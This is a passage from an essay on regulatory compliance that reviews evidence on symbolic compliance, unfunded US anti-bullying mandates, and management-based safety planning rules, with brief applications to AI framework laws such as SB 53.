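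Another review of Edelman's book, *Let's Talk* (2019), identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers and consultants who interpret the law for organisations. Dobbin gives a second example, from finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and companies responded with new ethics codes. Regulators endorsed the codes, but consultants had written them from a standard template with no means of enforcement. AI framework laws could also lead to symbolic compliance if a court or regulator treated a well-written framework as proof of safety.

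In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found that courts and regulators in many areas of American law, including environmental, securities and health care law, reduced or removed a company's liability if it could show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. But a company can easily imitate the signs of an effective programme, and a court can rarely tell the difference after the fact. Companies that meant to break the law could therefore buy a programme to protect themselves from liability. Honest companies had to buy extra programmes too, because courts treated companies without them harshly. Krawiec thought most managers were genuinely committed to preventing violations, but she found little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct.

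### When breaking the rule is cheaper

Krawiec gave two reasons why a company might adopt a programme that does not work. The managers may gain from the misconduct, perhaps through a bonus, while the shareholders pay most of the fine. Or breaking the law may be profitable for the company as a whole, because penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Economists have studied this second reason at least since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a self-interested firm complies only if

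C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty, and L is the other losses that follow detection, such as lost customers. If a breach could also hurt the firm directly, as a fire in its own factory would, that expected loss belongs on the right-hand side too, whether or not an inspector ever comes.

Suppose a factory would have to spend $400,000 a year to follow a safety rule. Inspectors catch 5% of violators each year, the fine is $2 million, and caught firms lose another $1 million in business. The expected cost of ignoring the rule is 5% of $3 million, or $150,000 a year, so the firm saves $250,000 a year by ignoring it. The government could make compliance cheaper than violation by raising the chance of detection above about 13%, or by raising the fine above $7 million.

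Krawiec's problem arises if the firm can buy an impressive policy manual for $20,000 and courts halve the fine for firms that have one. With the manual, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $20,000 plus 5% of $2 million, or $120,000, so paper compliance is now the cheapest option. Real compliance becomes cheapest only if the chance of detection exceeds 19%, so a discount meant to reward good programmes means inspectors must catch a larger share of violations to make firms comply.

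Managers rarely know the actual costs and benefits of carrying out a policy. Durand, Hawn and Ioannou (2017), in *Willing and Able*, argue that managers act on the costs and benefits they perceive, and so may do too much about one issue and too little about another. In their model, a firm may respond only symbolically to an issue its managers care about if real action looks too expensive. It may also take real action on an issue they care little about if the benefits look large enough. If they are right, one well-publicised prosecution might change conduct at many firms whose actual chance of getting caught has not changed.

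### When people lack the means

Other researchers think that much non-compliance involves no such calculation. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, social workers and other government employees who deal directly with the public. They typically have more cases than they can handle properly and much freedom in how they handle them. They therefore ration their effort, for example by making people wait, relying on routines or concentrating on the cases most likely to go well. Lipsky argued that these habits in effect become the policy. A school counsellor who has to investigate every bullying complaint might look into the worst ones and write up the rest in a sentence each.

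Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made a similar argument about countries in *On Compliance* (1993). They thought governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When governments fail, it is often because the terms are ambiguous, changes take time, or they lack the capacity. A poor country might join a pollution treaty, for example, without the staff to measure its own emissions. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred technical help, openness and negotiation to sanctions.

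George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that countries may comply with treaties mainly because the treaties require little more than those countries would have done anyway, and that more demanding agreements would need enforcement. Their objection also applies to domestic laws that largely codify existing practice, since high compliance with such a law is weak evidence of what would happen if it became stricter.

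Some organisations also misread a rule. An OECD (1993) paper on compliance lists failure to understand rules among the sources of non-compliance. Clearer guidance might help more in these cases than money or fines.

### Telling the explanations apart

It is hard to tell from outside why an organisation neglects a policy. The best test would change one thing at a time. For instance, a state could randomly divide its schools into four groups, giving one group money for staff, another surprise inspections with penalties, and a third a more precise rule, while leaving the fourth alone. Governments rarely do this, so researchers usually rely on weaker evidence.

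| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Organisations adopt the policy even where no law requires it, and the most visible ones feel the most pressure | Organisations drop the policy when they find it does not work |
| Vague law | Courts accept documents as proof; conduct improves when the rule becomes more specific | Conduct stays the same when the rule becomes more specific |
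| Deterrence | Conduct improves when inspections or fines increase, without new money | Organisations follow costly rules that nobody enforces |
| Lack of means | Poor organisations neglect the policy most, and costly duties suffer more than cheap ones | Rich organisations neglect cheap duties |

A grant that pays only for the required work lowers the cost of compliance, so it could help a willing organisation that lacked the money, but it could also persuade one that had found it cheaper to risk fines. A grant that an organisation can spend as it likes does not change that comparison. If conduct improves after an unrestricted grant, the organisation was probably willing to comply all along and could not afford to.

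The explanations can also be true at the same time. An overworked agency may write a vague rule, and a company that sees how rarely the agency inspects may then buy a manual and do nothing else.

### Policies that people follow but that do not work

All four explanations are mainly about the policy–practice gap. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that the means–ends gap has become more common than the policy–practice gap because outsiders now expect much more accountability and transparency, which makes it harder for an organisation to leave a policy unimplemented.

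*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of this research, describes a typical sequence. An organisation adopts a policy for show, then makes a real effort to carry it out once outsiders begin monitoring, but may still miss the goal. One of its examples is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

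Environmental treaties may be another example. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, notes that countries comply with them at a relatively high rate, yet global commons such as the oceans and the atmosphere continue to deteriorate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the deterioration might have been worse without the treaties.

Some research suggests the opposite. *Investigating New Types of "Decoupling"* (Schnyder, 2018) tracked company practices in four European countries that had changed their laws to protect minority shareholders, and found a policy–practice gap but no means–ends gap. It also cites work by Guillén and Capron, who found that stronger legal protection led to more developed stock markets, although the rules did not always change what companies did. These studies cover only one area of law, and researchers disagree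 on what counts as an "end". Establishing a general trend would require measuring both gaps in many fields over several decades.

Bromley and Powell's argument that the gap between policy and practice will shrink depends on outsiders monitoring organisations. If a mandate provides no money for checking, the main reason to expect that change is missing. Policies that are not carried out would therefore probably remain common under unfunded mandates, sometimes alongside policies that are carried out but do not achieve their purpose.

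### When practice catches up

An organisation may later carry out a policy it adopted for show. Meyer and Rowan saw that public displays of commitment can bind people. Staff who have publicly supported a policy often work informally to make things run well, partly to avoid embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall. A public promise also gives employees and journalists something specific to complain about when the organisation breaks it.

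Edelman's 1992 study offers some support for this. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, it showed that equal employment laws led organisations to change their structures first and their practices later, even though the organisations had a lot of influence over what compliance meant. This finding is more hopeful than her later book. Both could be right if practice improved for a while and then stalled once courts began to accept the structures as sufficient.

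Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a much more abrupt change at an urban elementary school. The school was officially committed to holding teachers accountable, but they had largely run their classrooms as they saw fit until a new principal began to monitor their work and enforce the policy. Hallett called this "recoupling". The teachers experienced it as turmoil. They no longer knew what to expect in their jobs, and they organised against her. One school is not enough to show how often this happens, but the teachers' reaction may help explain why administrators leave so many policies unenforced.

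## What happened when schools were told to stop bullying without money for the work?

All 50 American states have passed laws that require school districts to adopt an anti-bullying policy, but most of these laws do not say who will pay for training and prevention. Districts generally adopted the policies, but schools carried them out unevenly and neglected some duties that would have cost almost nothing. Researchers disagree about whether bullying fell, but two large national comparisons suggest that some or all of the laws reduced it by roughly a tenth.

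### New Jersey before and after the ruling

New Jersey's law was stricter than most. Besides appointing its specialist and safety team, every school had to report bullying incidents to the state. Shah reported that the bill had passed by wide margins with bipartisan support.

Allamuchy filed its complaint about the cost in August 2011, and at least five other districts passed resolutions in support. Vainieri Huttle, the bill's sponsor, answered that other districts had put the law into practice without complaint. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that they could afford it, because a district that ignored most of the law would have had no reason to complain.

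The duties remained in force at first after the Council ruled for Allamuchy. The legislature had about two months, until the Council published its written decision, to find money or change the law. Huttle looked for private donors and for other public funds the state could redirect.

In March, the legislature provided $1 million. New Jersey has roughly 600 school districts, so an equal split would have given each about $1,700, less than half of the $4,000 that Allamuchy thought it might have to pay its specialist. The money came to less than $80 for each of the 13,000 or more incidents that schools reported in the law's first year.

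Schools also had to work out much of what the law meant. Shepherd and Fast (2022), in *Administering New Anti-Bullying Law*, found that the state's middle schools responded very differently in this early period. Staff had to make fine judgments about what counted as bullying, take on several new roles and handle a lot of paperwork. Parents, district lawyers, state officials and private companies offered sometimes conflicting interpretations of the law. Each school heard a different mix of this advice, and its staff built their own approach from it.

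Two schools with the same budget could therefore apply the law differently, depending on whose advice they received. Edelman's research on employers had described lawyers and consultants spreading the same few measures everywhere. Shepherd and Fast think such advisers encourage conformity once the meaning of a law is fairly settled, which it was not in New Jersey. They add that the early differences matter because the practices schools adopt while a law's meaning is unsettled can later become legal requirements.

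### How much of the law did schools carry out?

The most detailed measurements come from North Carolina, whose School Violence Prevention Act became law in June 2009. Districts had to adopt a policy by the end of that year and train all employees by 1 March 2010. Researchers surveyed members of a statewide association of educators between November 2010 and January 2011. Hall and Dawes (2019), in *Is Fidelity of Implementation of an Anti-Bullying Policy Related to Student Bullying*, analysed answers from 588 educators in 324 schools. Related papers cover 505 and 634 educators, apparently from the same survey, so the papers do not independently confirm each other.

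The survey measured implementation fidelity with nine questions. Three asked whether the educator had received training on the law, how often staff knew whom to tell about bullying, and how often pupils knew. Another three asked whether the local policy listed the eight characteristics that the law protected (such as race, disability and sexual orientation), whether training covered them, and whether pupils had heard about them. The last three asked how often staff reported bullying based on these characteristics, how often officials investigated the reports, and how often the school took suitable action against the bully. The researchers converted each answer to a percentage, with "always" as 100% and "sometimes" as 50%, and averaged the nine.

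Average scores for the nine parts ranged from 35% to 91%. Training was probably near the bottom of that range, since Hall and Chapman (2016) found that 63% of the 634 educators had received no training on the law. The deadline for training everyone had passed more than eight months before the survey. A quarter of the educators did not always know whom to tell about an incident in their own school.

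Schools also protected some groups better than others. *Fidelity of Implementation of a State Antibullying Policy* (2018) reports that local policies most often listed race and least often listed sexual orientation and gender identity, although the law named all three. The same difference appeared at almost every later stage. Staff were most likely to have had training on racial bullying, and schools were most likely to report, investigate and act on it. They were least likely to do so for bullying about sexual orientation or gender identity.

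These figures come from educators' own accounts and could be too high or too low. Only 13% of the roughly 5,000 people invited answered. Those who did may have cared more about bullying than their colleagues and so judged their schools more harshly, or they may have been reluctant to admit that their school was breaking the law. The four people who wrote the questions had campaigned for the law, so they knew it well but were not neutral. An educator who did not know whether training had covered a particular group added nothing to the school's score, so the survey partly measured what staff knew.

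*The Role of School Context in Implementing a Statewide Anti-Bullying Policy*, the paper on 505 educators, also found that administrators tended to rate both their school's fidelity to the policy and its teachers' protection of pupils higher than teachers and other staff did. Administrators may know about investigations that teachers never see, or they may be reluctant to give low ratings because they are responsible for carrying out the law. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it probably reached few administrators, who made up only 4% of the sample of 588. Still, an outsider who asked only the head of a school would probably have got too favourable a picture.

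The same paper found lower fidelity in larger schools, in elementary schools compared with high schools, and in schools that suspended more pupils. Schools with more discipline problems therefore seem to have carried out less of the law, perhaps because their staff were busy dealing with those problems.

Surveys elsewhere also found that schools carried out some duties much more often than others. Hall and Dawes collected results from earlier studies, and the table gives the lowest and highest figures for each duty.

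| Duty | Share of educators who said it had happened |
|---|---|
| The school system adopted a local policy | 51–98% |
| They received training on the policy | 39–94% |
| The school told pupils about the policy | 56–84% |
| The school had a procedure for reporting bullying | 60–94% |
| The school had a procedure for investigating reports | 78–92% |
| The school offered mental health help to pupils involved | 52–80% |

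The surveys covered different places and years, so the ranges do not rank the duties reliably, but they give some support to the idea that schools neglect expensive duties first. In the survey with the lowest figure, 78% of educators said their school had a procedure for investigating reports, which someone can write in an afternoon. The lowest figures for training and mental health help were 39% and 52%.

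The gap between adopting a policy and using it also appears in other states. *Evaluation of the Implementation of Anti-Bullying Legislation in Schools* found that 144 of the 145 middle school administrators who answered a survey in one Midwestern state had a policy. On average, they rated their success at 8.9 out of 10 for developing policies and 6.5 for finding effective ways to deal with the bullies. All 42 Pennsylvania districts in *Teachers’ Perceptions of Bullying of Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Transgender, and Questioning (LGBTQ)* had the policy that state law required, but most of the policies named no particular group as needing protection. In 2019, New Mexico required schools to protect LGBTQ pupils explicitly, but many participants in the study *Power and resistance in schools* knew little or nothing about the law in the two school years after it passed.

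### What Iowa's administrators lacked

Surveys like these can show which duties schools neglected but not why. The best source on the reasons is *Implementation of Antibullying Legislation in Iowa Schools*, by Bruening, Orengo-Aguayo and colleagues. It draws on 47 interviews, each lasting an hour or more, with principals, superintendents and other administrators in 2013 and 2014, about six years after the state's law took effect. The law required every district to have a policy and a procedure for investigations, but only encouraged training and prevention programmes. The paper points out that the law, like most states' laws, named no source of money for these programmes.

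Several administrators blamed the legislature for this. "Everybody has a policy . . . big deal," said one, who thought the work might not get done without support. Others wanted to hire specialists in children's behaviour but could not, mainly because of cuts to mental health funding. Teachers already had more duties than they could manage. One district administrator thought time was even scarcer than money, and two school administrators said pressure to raise academic results took effort away from pupils' social and emotional needs.

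Many of the administrators' other complaints had little to do with money. They found the legal definition of bullying clear but hard to apply to actual incidents. They did not know how far they were responsible for what pupils did online or outside school. Some districts sent the state every suspected case, while others sent only the cases they had confirmed. One administrator worried that the state might single out a district for reporting a hundred cases when it had confirmed only two. If other districts shared that fear, the least honest schools would have reported the fewest cases.

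Iowa had set up an information website and held training sessions around the state. Some administrators praised the help they got from their regional education agency, but many did not know where to look for it. Paying for more guidance would not have helped them much unless someone also told them it existed.

Bruening and colleagues chose districts at random within each region and type of area, but only 17 of the 95 public schools they approached completed an interview. The interviews also give only the administrators' side. People responsible for a neglected duty have a reason to blame the lawmakers who imposed it, and the researchers did not check the accounts against budgets or what teachers saw. The complaints about unclear rules are easier to believe than those about money, because they were specific and New Jersey's schools had similar trouble.

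### Did bullying fall?

Pupils are not reliably safer in schools that have an anti-bullying policy. Hall reviewed 21 studies of such policies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions for School Bullying*, and published the review as an article in 2017. Some studies found less bullying in schools with a policy, while others found no difference. More educators thought the policies worked than thought they did not. Policies seemed to do more against direct bullying than against indirect bullying, such as spreading rumours. LGBTQ pupils suffered less harassment in schools whose policies named sexual orientation and gender identity, although those schools may have been more welcoming to begin with.

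The results are mixed partly because comparing schools with and without a policy groups schools that follow their policy with schools that have forgotten about it. In North Carolina, Hall and Dawes had educators score how much of the policy their school carried out. Educators who gave scores 25 points higher tended to rate bullying about 0.3 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, after adjustment for differences between schools. An earlier New York study by Cosgrove and Nickerson found a similar link.

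The same person supplied both ratings, so a teacher who likes the school may report that it follows the policy and that its pupils are kind to each other, while one who dislikes it may report the opposite. A good principal could also produce both results without the policy having any effect. The North Carolina result is therefore consistent with less bullying because schools carried out the policy, but it could also appear if the policy did nothing.

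*Associations between antibullying policies and bullying in 25 states*, by Hatzenbuehler, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, avoided this problem by using pupils' own reports of bullying and taking the strength of each law from a federal review of its text. The reports came from 63,635 high school pupils in the 2011 round of a national survey. Pupils in states whose law had at least one of the recommended components had 24% lower odds of being bullied than pupils in states whose law had none. If 20% of pupils would otherwise report bullying, that reduction in odds would bring the figure down to about 16%.

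Bullying was less common in states whose laws defined the prohibited behaviour, stated where they applied and required districts to write their own policies. The number of components in a law was not associated with bullying rates. The data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether the laws reduced bullying or states with less bullying happened to write better laws.

### Comparing states before and after a law

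A stronger method compares the change in bullying in a state that passes a law with the change over the same years in states without one. Suppose bullying falls from 22% to 18% of pupils in a state with a new law, and from 22% to 20% in neighbouring states without one. The estimated effect of the law is the extra fall of two percentage points. This estimate is reasonable only if bullying would have changed by a similar amount in all these states without the law.

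Sabia and Bass (2015), in *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?*, used the method on national and state surveys of high school pupils from 1993 to 2013. The typical law had no clear effect on fights at school, threats with weapons, or the number of pupils who stayed at home because they felt unsafe. They estimated that the average law reduced bullying by 3.5% to 4.5%, or less than one pupil in a hundred, though the survey asked about bullying only from 2009.

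Sabia and Bass found that the laws with the strictest requirements for district policies were associated with 8–12% less bullying and 7–13% less violence at school. The strictness ratings came from the federal review, which had scored each state's law from 0 to 2 on 16 components, with higher scores for precise commands and clear accountability. A requirement to keep written records and let people report bullying anonymously seemed especially useful, and was associated with 25% fewer pupils reporting weapon threats or injuries. But states that adopted this requirement usually adopted other strict ones at the same time, so it is hard to know which of them mattered.

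The study misleadingly describes these strict laws as "strictly enforced". The federal scores came from lawyers reading the statutes, and nobody checked what the schools did. New Jersey was one of five states with at least four of the five requirements that Sabia and Bass thought most likely to deter bullies, so its pupils counted as living under a strictly enforced law even while its legislature was looking for the money to pay for it. The study actually tests whether a law with a demanding text is followed by less bullying. Less bullying does seem to have followed, on average across those states, but that average is little evidence about New Jersey alone.

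A later study, Muratori and Sabia's *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors* (2020), found a larger effect for the average law. Using bullying data up to 2019, it estimated that a law reduced the share of pupils who reported bullying at school by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points from an average of about 19%, a fall of 9–12%. The estimated effect grew to between 4 and 5 points two or more years after the law, as one would expect if schools needed time to put the law into practice.

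Bullying already looked 1.4 to 2.4 points lower in the survey just before a state adopted its law than in earlier surveys. The study treats this difference as noise because it was not statistically significant, but it is about as large as the main effect, so part of the fall may have begun before the law did. The estimate also depends on states that passed their laws after the bullying question first appeared in 2009, and those states may not be typical. Joseph Sabia worked on both studies, so they are less independent than two studies from different teams.

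*Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying* (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025) summarises other studies that used similar methods but reached different results. Nikolaou (2017) used incidents reported by schools rather than pupils' answers, and found up to 8.4% fewer incidents in states with laws. Dasgupta (2019) used the same pupil survey as Sabia and Bass, but found that cyberbullying laws were associated with an 11–17% rise in reported victimisation. Some earlier studies found almost no relationship. The results differ partly because Dasgupta counted weak and strong laws equally, while Sabia and Bass separated them.

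Dasgupta interpreted the rise as a success, because one aim of the laws is to get more victims to come forward. This may be right, but it makes the laws hard to test. If a fall in reports means less bullying and a rise means better reporting, both count as success. Questions about particular events, such as a fight or a day missed out of fear, are less prone to this problem than questions about whether someone was "bullied", and the typical law had little effect on answers about such events.

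### Iowa and Georgia

Iowa is one of the few states that surveyed pupils about bullying before its anti-bullying law took effect in 2007. *Evaluation of Iowa's anti-bullying law* (Ramirez, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2016) compared about 253,000 answers from 2005, 2008 and 2010. Bullying rose and then partly fell. The odds that a pupil was excluded or had rumours spread about them were 24% higher in 2008 than before the law, and still 8% higher in 2010. By then, physical bullying had returned to about its original level, but the odds of cyberbullying were 47% higher.

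Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the law made pupils more aware of bullying and so more likely to report it. The survey described particular acts, such as being hit or left out on purpose, which should have limited this effect without removing it. The survey also moved from paper to the internet between 2005 and 2008, which alone could have changed the answers. With no other state for comparison, we cannot tell whether bullying in Iowa would have risen more without the law.

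The study has better evidence on what adults did, because it comes from pupils, who had less reason than staff to make the school look good. After adjustment for differences between pupils, the share who said that teachers or other adults often tried to stop bullying was 76% before the law, 74% a year after it and 73% after three years. This matters because bullying was much rarer where adults stepped in more. Pupils who had learned to expect help might have judged the same teachers more harshly, but their answers show little sign that the law improved teachers' conduct.

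Georgia's results look more impressive at first. The state toughened its anti-bullying law in 2010 and again in 2015, when it extended the rules to cyberbullying off school property. Using 3.5 million survey answers, Ahmadiani and colleagues estimate that victimisation fell by 9 percentage points after the first change and by 20 to 31 points after the second, depending on the model.

These figures are too large to take literally. About 20% of pupils reported bullying after the 2015 law, so a fall of 31 points implies that about half of pupils would have reported it without the law. Only about 16% did before the 2010 law. In the raw figures, bullying rose by 6 points after the 2010 law and fell by 3 points after the 2015 one. The survey also changed its question in the 2014 school year and its possible answers in 2015, when the second law took effect. Ahmadiani and colleagues acknowledge that,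 without a comparison group, they may not be able to attribute the changes to the laws.

Trials of anti-bullying programmes compare schools that actually run a programme with schools that do not, so their results are a useful benchmark for the effect of a law. *The World Health Organization's Health Promoting Schools framework*, a review of such trials, found that the programmes cut the odds of being bullied by 17% on average. If 20% of pupils would otherwise be bullied, that is a fall of nearly 3 percentage points, only a little more than the 1.8 to 2.4 points that Muratori and Sabia estimate for a law.

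The national estimates may be somewhat too high, since it would be surprising if a law that many schools only partly carried out did almost as much good as a programme that researchers helped schools run. But laws might also work in ways that programmes do not, such as by making bullies expect punishment. A small reduction in bullying seems more likely than none, and the evidence for it is best where the law was specific.

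### Were school wellness policies any different?

Schools might do better with a simpler mandate than one on bullying, which is hard to define and often upsetting to deal with. School wellness policies offer a rough test of this. In 2004 Congress required every district in the federal school meals programme to adopt one by the start of the 2006–07 school year, but gave districts no dedicated money to carry it out. The policy had to include goals for nutrition education and physical activity, standards for food sold at school, and a plan for measuring whether schools followed it.

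Most districts soon had a written nutrition policy too. Researchers in the Bridging the Gap programme collected policies from districts across the country and found that many were incomplete or weakly worded, and encouraged schools to act rather than requiring them to. In Connecticut, Marlene Schwartz and colleagues (2012) found that schools put more of the policy into practice when it was more complete and more strongly worded. This resembles the pattern for anti-bullying laws, and the evidence has the same weakness, because a district that cares about nutrition will probably both write a firmer policy and work harder to follow it.

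When Congress returned to the subject in 2010, it focused on accountability by requiring districts to tell the public about their policies and periodically measure how well schools followed them. A 2016 federal rule required an assessment at least every three years. It is difficult to say whether the policies improved children's health, partly because new federal standards for school meals in 2012 could have changed what pupils ate regardless of their district's policy. But bullying policies are evidently not the only ones to be adopted quickly and then followed unevenly.

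### How much of the problem was money?

Some of the work needed money, such as hiring counsellors or releasing teachers for a day of training. Iowa's administrators had good reason to complain that the law gave more work to people who were already overworked. Schools that do the work without new funding have to take the money from something else. Sabia and Bass warn that schools might cut sports or other extracurricular activities, or let the quality of teaching fall, and that this could weaken the friendships and sense of belonging that help to prevent bullying.

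North Carolina's survey suggests that lack of money was not the whole problem. Listing sexual orientation in a policy costs no more than listing race, and a training session that covers one can cover the other. Yet schools consistently did less about sexual orientation and gender identity. The list of protected groups had been highly controversial when the legislature debated the law, so reluctance is a more likely explanation than lack of money. Some schools may also have had fewer reports of this kind of bullying, but that would not explain why the policies left out these categories. Telling staff whom to contact about an incident also costs little, yet a quarter of educators did not always know.

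Data on school spending don't show clearly whether more money would have helped. Hall and Dawes found no significant link between a school's total spending per pupil and bullying. But they compared schools that carried out the policy equally well, so if money helps by letting a school carry out more of it, their method would have hidden the benefit. In Georgia, schools that spent more on pupil services had, if anything, slightly more reported bullying, perhaps because schools with more problems spend more on dealing with them. Georgia's stricter law was associated with a smaller fall in bullying at schools with more pupils on subsidised lunches. This could be because poorer schools lacked the means to carry it out, but the finding depends on the same doubtful estimates.

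People most often want to fund training, and there are some grounds for it. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, a recent review, lists a lack of staff training among the reasons state laws have not worked well. But in North Carolina, training had no significant link with less bullying after researchers accounted for the policy's other eight parts. The two parts that did have a significant link were pupils knowing whom to tell and schools acting against bullies. Training may have helped bring those about, in which case it was useful, but only as a first step. A school that paid for a training day and then did nothing about the reports it received would probably have wasted its money.

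Clearer rules cost much less than staff. Schools in New Jersey and Iowa lost time to disputes about what the law covered, and the states could have settled many of them with worked examples and someone to answer questions. Specific laws also had better results, which suggests that clarity helps, but they tended to demand more too, so clarity may not be the only reason they worked better.

Leadership is harder to measure. In *‘It’s All About Context’*, Pearce, Monks and colleagues (2022) studied how schools put bullying prevention into practice. They identified strong and committed leaders as one driver of quality, separate from resources and staff skills. In New Mexico, the few people who knew about the new law and tried to train others had more success in districts whose leaders were willing to spread the word. In a district with uninterested leaders, a grant could pay for a coordinator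 but would not ensure that anyone listened to her.

None of this research compares schools that received money for an anti-bullying mandate with similar schools that did not. The national studies compare states that had a law with states that had not yet passed one. Since most of the laws specified no funding, these studies mainly estimate what a mandate achieves without funding. We might have learned more from New Jersey's $1 million if the state had awarded a few hundred grants by lottery, each large enough to pay a school's specialist, and then asked pupils in the winning and losing schools how often adults stepped in.

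## Do required safety plans change conduct when inspections are rare?

Laws that require firms to write their own safety plans can change conduct without much inspection, mainly when following the plan saves the firm money. When following the plan costs money, firms usually need some reason to think someone will notice if they ignore it. American chemical companies that promised their trade association to follow good practice, but faced no real penalty for failing to, cut pollution no faster than their competitors. Inspectors also need to know where to look. When an Indian state doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random, compliance improved only slightly.

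### A plan instead of a fixed standard

A government that wants to prevent food poisoning could require every factory to install a certain kind of refrigerator, or it could limit the bacteria in the finished food. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third approach, requiring each factory to work out where its food could become contaminated and plan how to prevent it.

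Coglianese and Lazer think a required plan makes most sense when neither equipment rules nor limits on results would work well. Equipment rules work best when factories are similar and their technology changes slowly, and limits on results work only when the government can measure those results at a reasonable cost. Preventing chemical accidents is a good example of where plans make sense, because thousands of plants use different processes, no laboratory test can show whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and accidents are too rare to reveal which plants are careless.

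SB 53 is an example of management-based regulation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that this approach suits AI because the systems vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules. They compare it to a leash, which protects people only while someone holds it. In their account, the holders are mainly the company's own managers and engineers, so the government still needs a way to tell whether they are controlling the risks.

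Checking whether a firm is managed well is harder than checking whether it has a piece of equipment, such as a refrigerator, because people can disagree about what good management is. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from start-up to emergency shutdown. An inspector can check such a list more easily, but a very detailed rule removes the flexibility that was the reason for requiring a plan.

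### When a firm has reason to follow its plan

Coglianese and Lazer treat compliance as two decisions. A firm first decides whether to do the planning and then, once it knows what the plan would cost, whether to carry it out. It weighs that cost against the expected penalty, as in Becker's model, but some plans save more than they cost, so the firm has reason to carry them out even without a penalty.

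Some firms would profit from a plan but never look for the savings, because they expect looking to cost more than it would save. The law only has to make these firms look. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason either to plan properly or to act on what they find, in which case the government has to check that they do both.

Forcing firms to carry out their plans can also discourage them from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 to it on average. But if the firm also sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix, it would lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the study. The firm therefore has a reason to skip the study, or to do it and leave the expensive problem out of the plan. An AI developer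 has a similar reason to avoid testing for a danger that its framework would then oblige it to fix.

### State laws on toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act relies on plans that pay for themselves. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through their facilities and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to follow it and the public cannot see it. SB 53 is stricter on both points, but it has no equivalent of the planner.

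In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. A facility could say this after completing a single cheap project, so firms may still have ignored most of their plans. Massachusetts partly credited its planning law for a 41% fall in toxic chemical use and an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But many other New England states also cut emissions faster than the national average, without a comparable law.

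Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, provides a better test. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could compare plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Those under planning laws reduced their total releases by more pounds than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produced less waste.

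A nationwide change, such as cheaper clean technology, could explain the fall in Massachusetts, but it is less likely to explain this difference because it would have affected both groups of plants. States that passed planning laws might have differed in other ways, such as being more opposed to pollution generally. But because it followed so many plants over time, Bennear's study is the strongest evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do.

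Her data on releases came from the plants' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, found that stronger monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants reported, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures. A plant that expects a check might report pollution it had previously left out, so, as with bullying reports, the numbers could get worse because the law was working. The same study found clearer benefits from programmes that made it cheaper to prevent pollution, which led to significantly lower releases.

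### Food plants with and without inspectors

American food safety rules go further than the Massachusetts law by requiring firms to follow their plans and allowing inspectors to examine their records. Since the late 1990s, processors of meat, poultry and fish have had to identify each step where food could become contaminated, set limits for that step, such as a maximum temperature, and record whether they stay within those limits.

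Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration managed to visit fish processors only once a year. The inspector examined a single product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Canada required processors to get their plans approved in advance, but the American agency apparently lacked the resources to do the same.

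The Department of Agriculture, by contrast, had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. Yet its in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000–01 found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the firm had not fully analysed its hazards. The 47 were fewer than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, more visits would not have solved the problem the reviews exposed, because inspectors could see whether workers were following the safety plan but generally lacked the expertise in microbes to judge whether the plan was any good. Staff at two of the largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their area.

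Salmonella contamination fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the meat and poultry rules took effect. The department introduced limits on salmonella as part of the same reform, so the fall may have come from the limits, the plans or both.

How often inspectors need to visit also depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration, but a plant might clean its surfaces only when an inspector is there. By the same reasoning, a yearly visit to an AI developer could confirm that it has a safety team, but checking that the team ran every promised test would require records the inspector had reason to trust.

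### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

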